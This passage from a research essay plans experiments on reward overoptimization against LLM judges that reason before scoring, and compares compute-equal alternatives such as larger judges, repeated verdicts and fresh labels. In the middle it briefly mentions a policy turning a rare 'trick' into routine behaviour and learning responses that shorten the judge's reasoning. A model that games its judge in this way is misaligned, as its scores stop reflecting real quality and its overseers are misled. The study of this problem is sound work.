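The curve reaches 7.3 nats, but the fall in gold reward may be too small to detect by then. At n = 4,096, each prompt supplies only one winning response. If the winners' gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06. In the earlier example, gold reward peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats and is only 0.01 lower at 7.3 nats. The fall would be twice the standard error only if the peak came before roughly 4 nats. For later peaks, the estimated position depends on extrapolating the formula.

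The study can still reliably show how thinking changes the early slope and the quality reached at each n, because the evaluator judges the same responses at every thinking budget. The stored scores can also be used to reweight the responses by exponential tilting, as in the earlier toy model, which gives a second curve without any more judging. Aouad and colleagues also applied exponential tilting to their stored responses.

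Neither method can produce a response that the starting policy didn't write. A trick that appears once in 100,000 responses would turn up about 12 times in the pool, which is too rare to affect the average much, but reinforcement learning could make it routine. Best-of-n also can't reproduce the late surge in Liu and colleagues' runs, or show a policy learning to write responses that shorten the judge's reasoning. The expensive runs are therefore still necessary if longer thinking helps in best-of-n, though they become harder to justify if it gives no benefit even there.

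### Would the same compute do more elsewhere?

Even if longer thinking raises the peak, another use of the same compute might raise it more. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that writing a token takes 2P operations for a model with P parameters. Reading a token takes about the same number. If the request and response total 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads them and writes 4,000 tokens uses 8 × 10¹³ operations per verdict. The table shows other ways to use that much compute.

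| Option | Version with equal cost |
|---|---|
| Longer thinking | 8B judge, one chain of 4,000 tokens |
| Larger judge without reasoning | 40B judge that scores at once |
| Larger judge with shorter reasoning | 14B judge, about 1,860 tokens |
| Averaged verdicts | 8B judge, 16 chains of 250 tokens, if it reads the response only once |
| Fresh labels | 8B judge with 1,000 tokens, plus about 350,000 labels per run from a 70B scalar model |

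The last row assumes about a million responses per run and leaves out the compute needed to retrain the judge on the labels. If people supply the labels, the comparison has to be in money rather than compute.

A larger judge is a strong alternative to more thinking. In a fit to Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing results, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for policies trained against non-reasoning judges and 116 for those trained against reasoning judges. Their study didn't equalize compute, but a non-reasoning judge also uses less compute per verdict.

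Averaging repeated checks can reduce the number of solutions needed but increase the total compute. Singhi and colleagues had a model solve competition mathematics problems and check each solution 32 times. Choosing the solution with the best average verdict needed only a quarter as many solutions to match a simple majority vote over answers. But each check was about twice as long as a solution, so producing and checking one solution took as much compute as producing 65 without checks. Measured by total compute, checking needed up to eight times as much as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

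Retraining the judge on fresh labels teaches it about what the policy has recently learned to write, which longer thinking can't do. By Gao and colleagues' formula, one retraining halfway through a run adds βd log 2. In the earlier example, with a peak of 1.79 at 20 nats, this adds 1.24 at the same distance. The estimate is probably optimistic, but it is large enough to make fresh labels a serious alternative to longer thinking. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tests a related use of compute, in which a stronger verifier checks a limited number of responses during training.

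The main plot should show the gold reward of the best checkpoint so far, scored by the independent standard, against total compute on a log scale. Total compute includes generating the policy's outputs, updating the policy, all judging and any new labels. Each option gets one line with a band for the spread between seeds, and the option with the highest line at a given budget is the best use of that budget. A best-so-far line can't show a decline, so a second plot should show current gold reward against d.

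For best-of-n, each line shows one judge with one thinking budget, and n doubles from each point to the next. If the judge writes V verdicts per response, each λ times as long as the response, the compute needed is proportional to n(1 + λV). For example, if responses average 500 tokens and the judge writes one 1,000-token verdict for each, λ is 2, and writing and judging 64 responses takes as much compute as writing 192 without judging them.

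Researchers should also report how each run divides its compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained policies on mathematics with equal total compute. With rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest training reward often used about 72% of their compute to update the policy. With a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, that share was about 44%, partly because the reward model used some of the compute. The best split also depended on how success was measured. Researchers should therefore tune the number of responses and updates separately for each option. Otherwise, a good judge could lose only because its policy had too few training steps.
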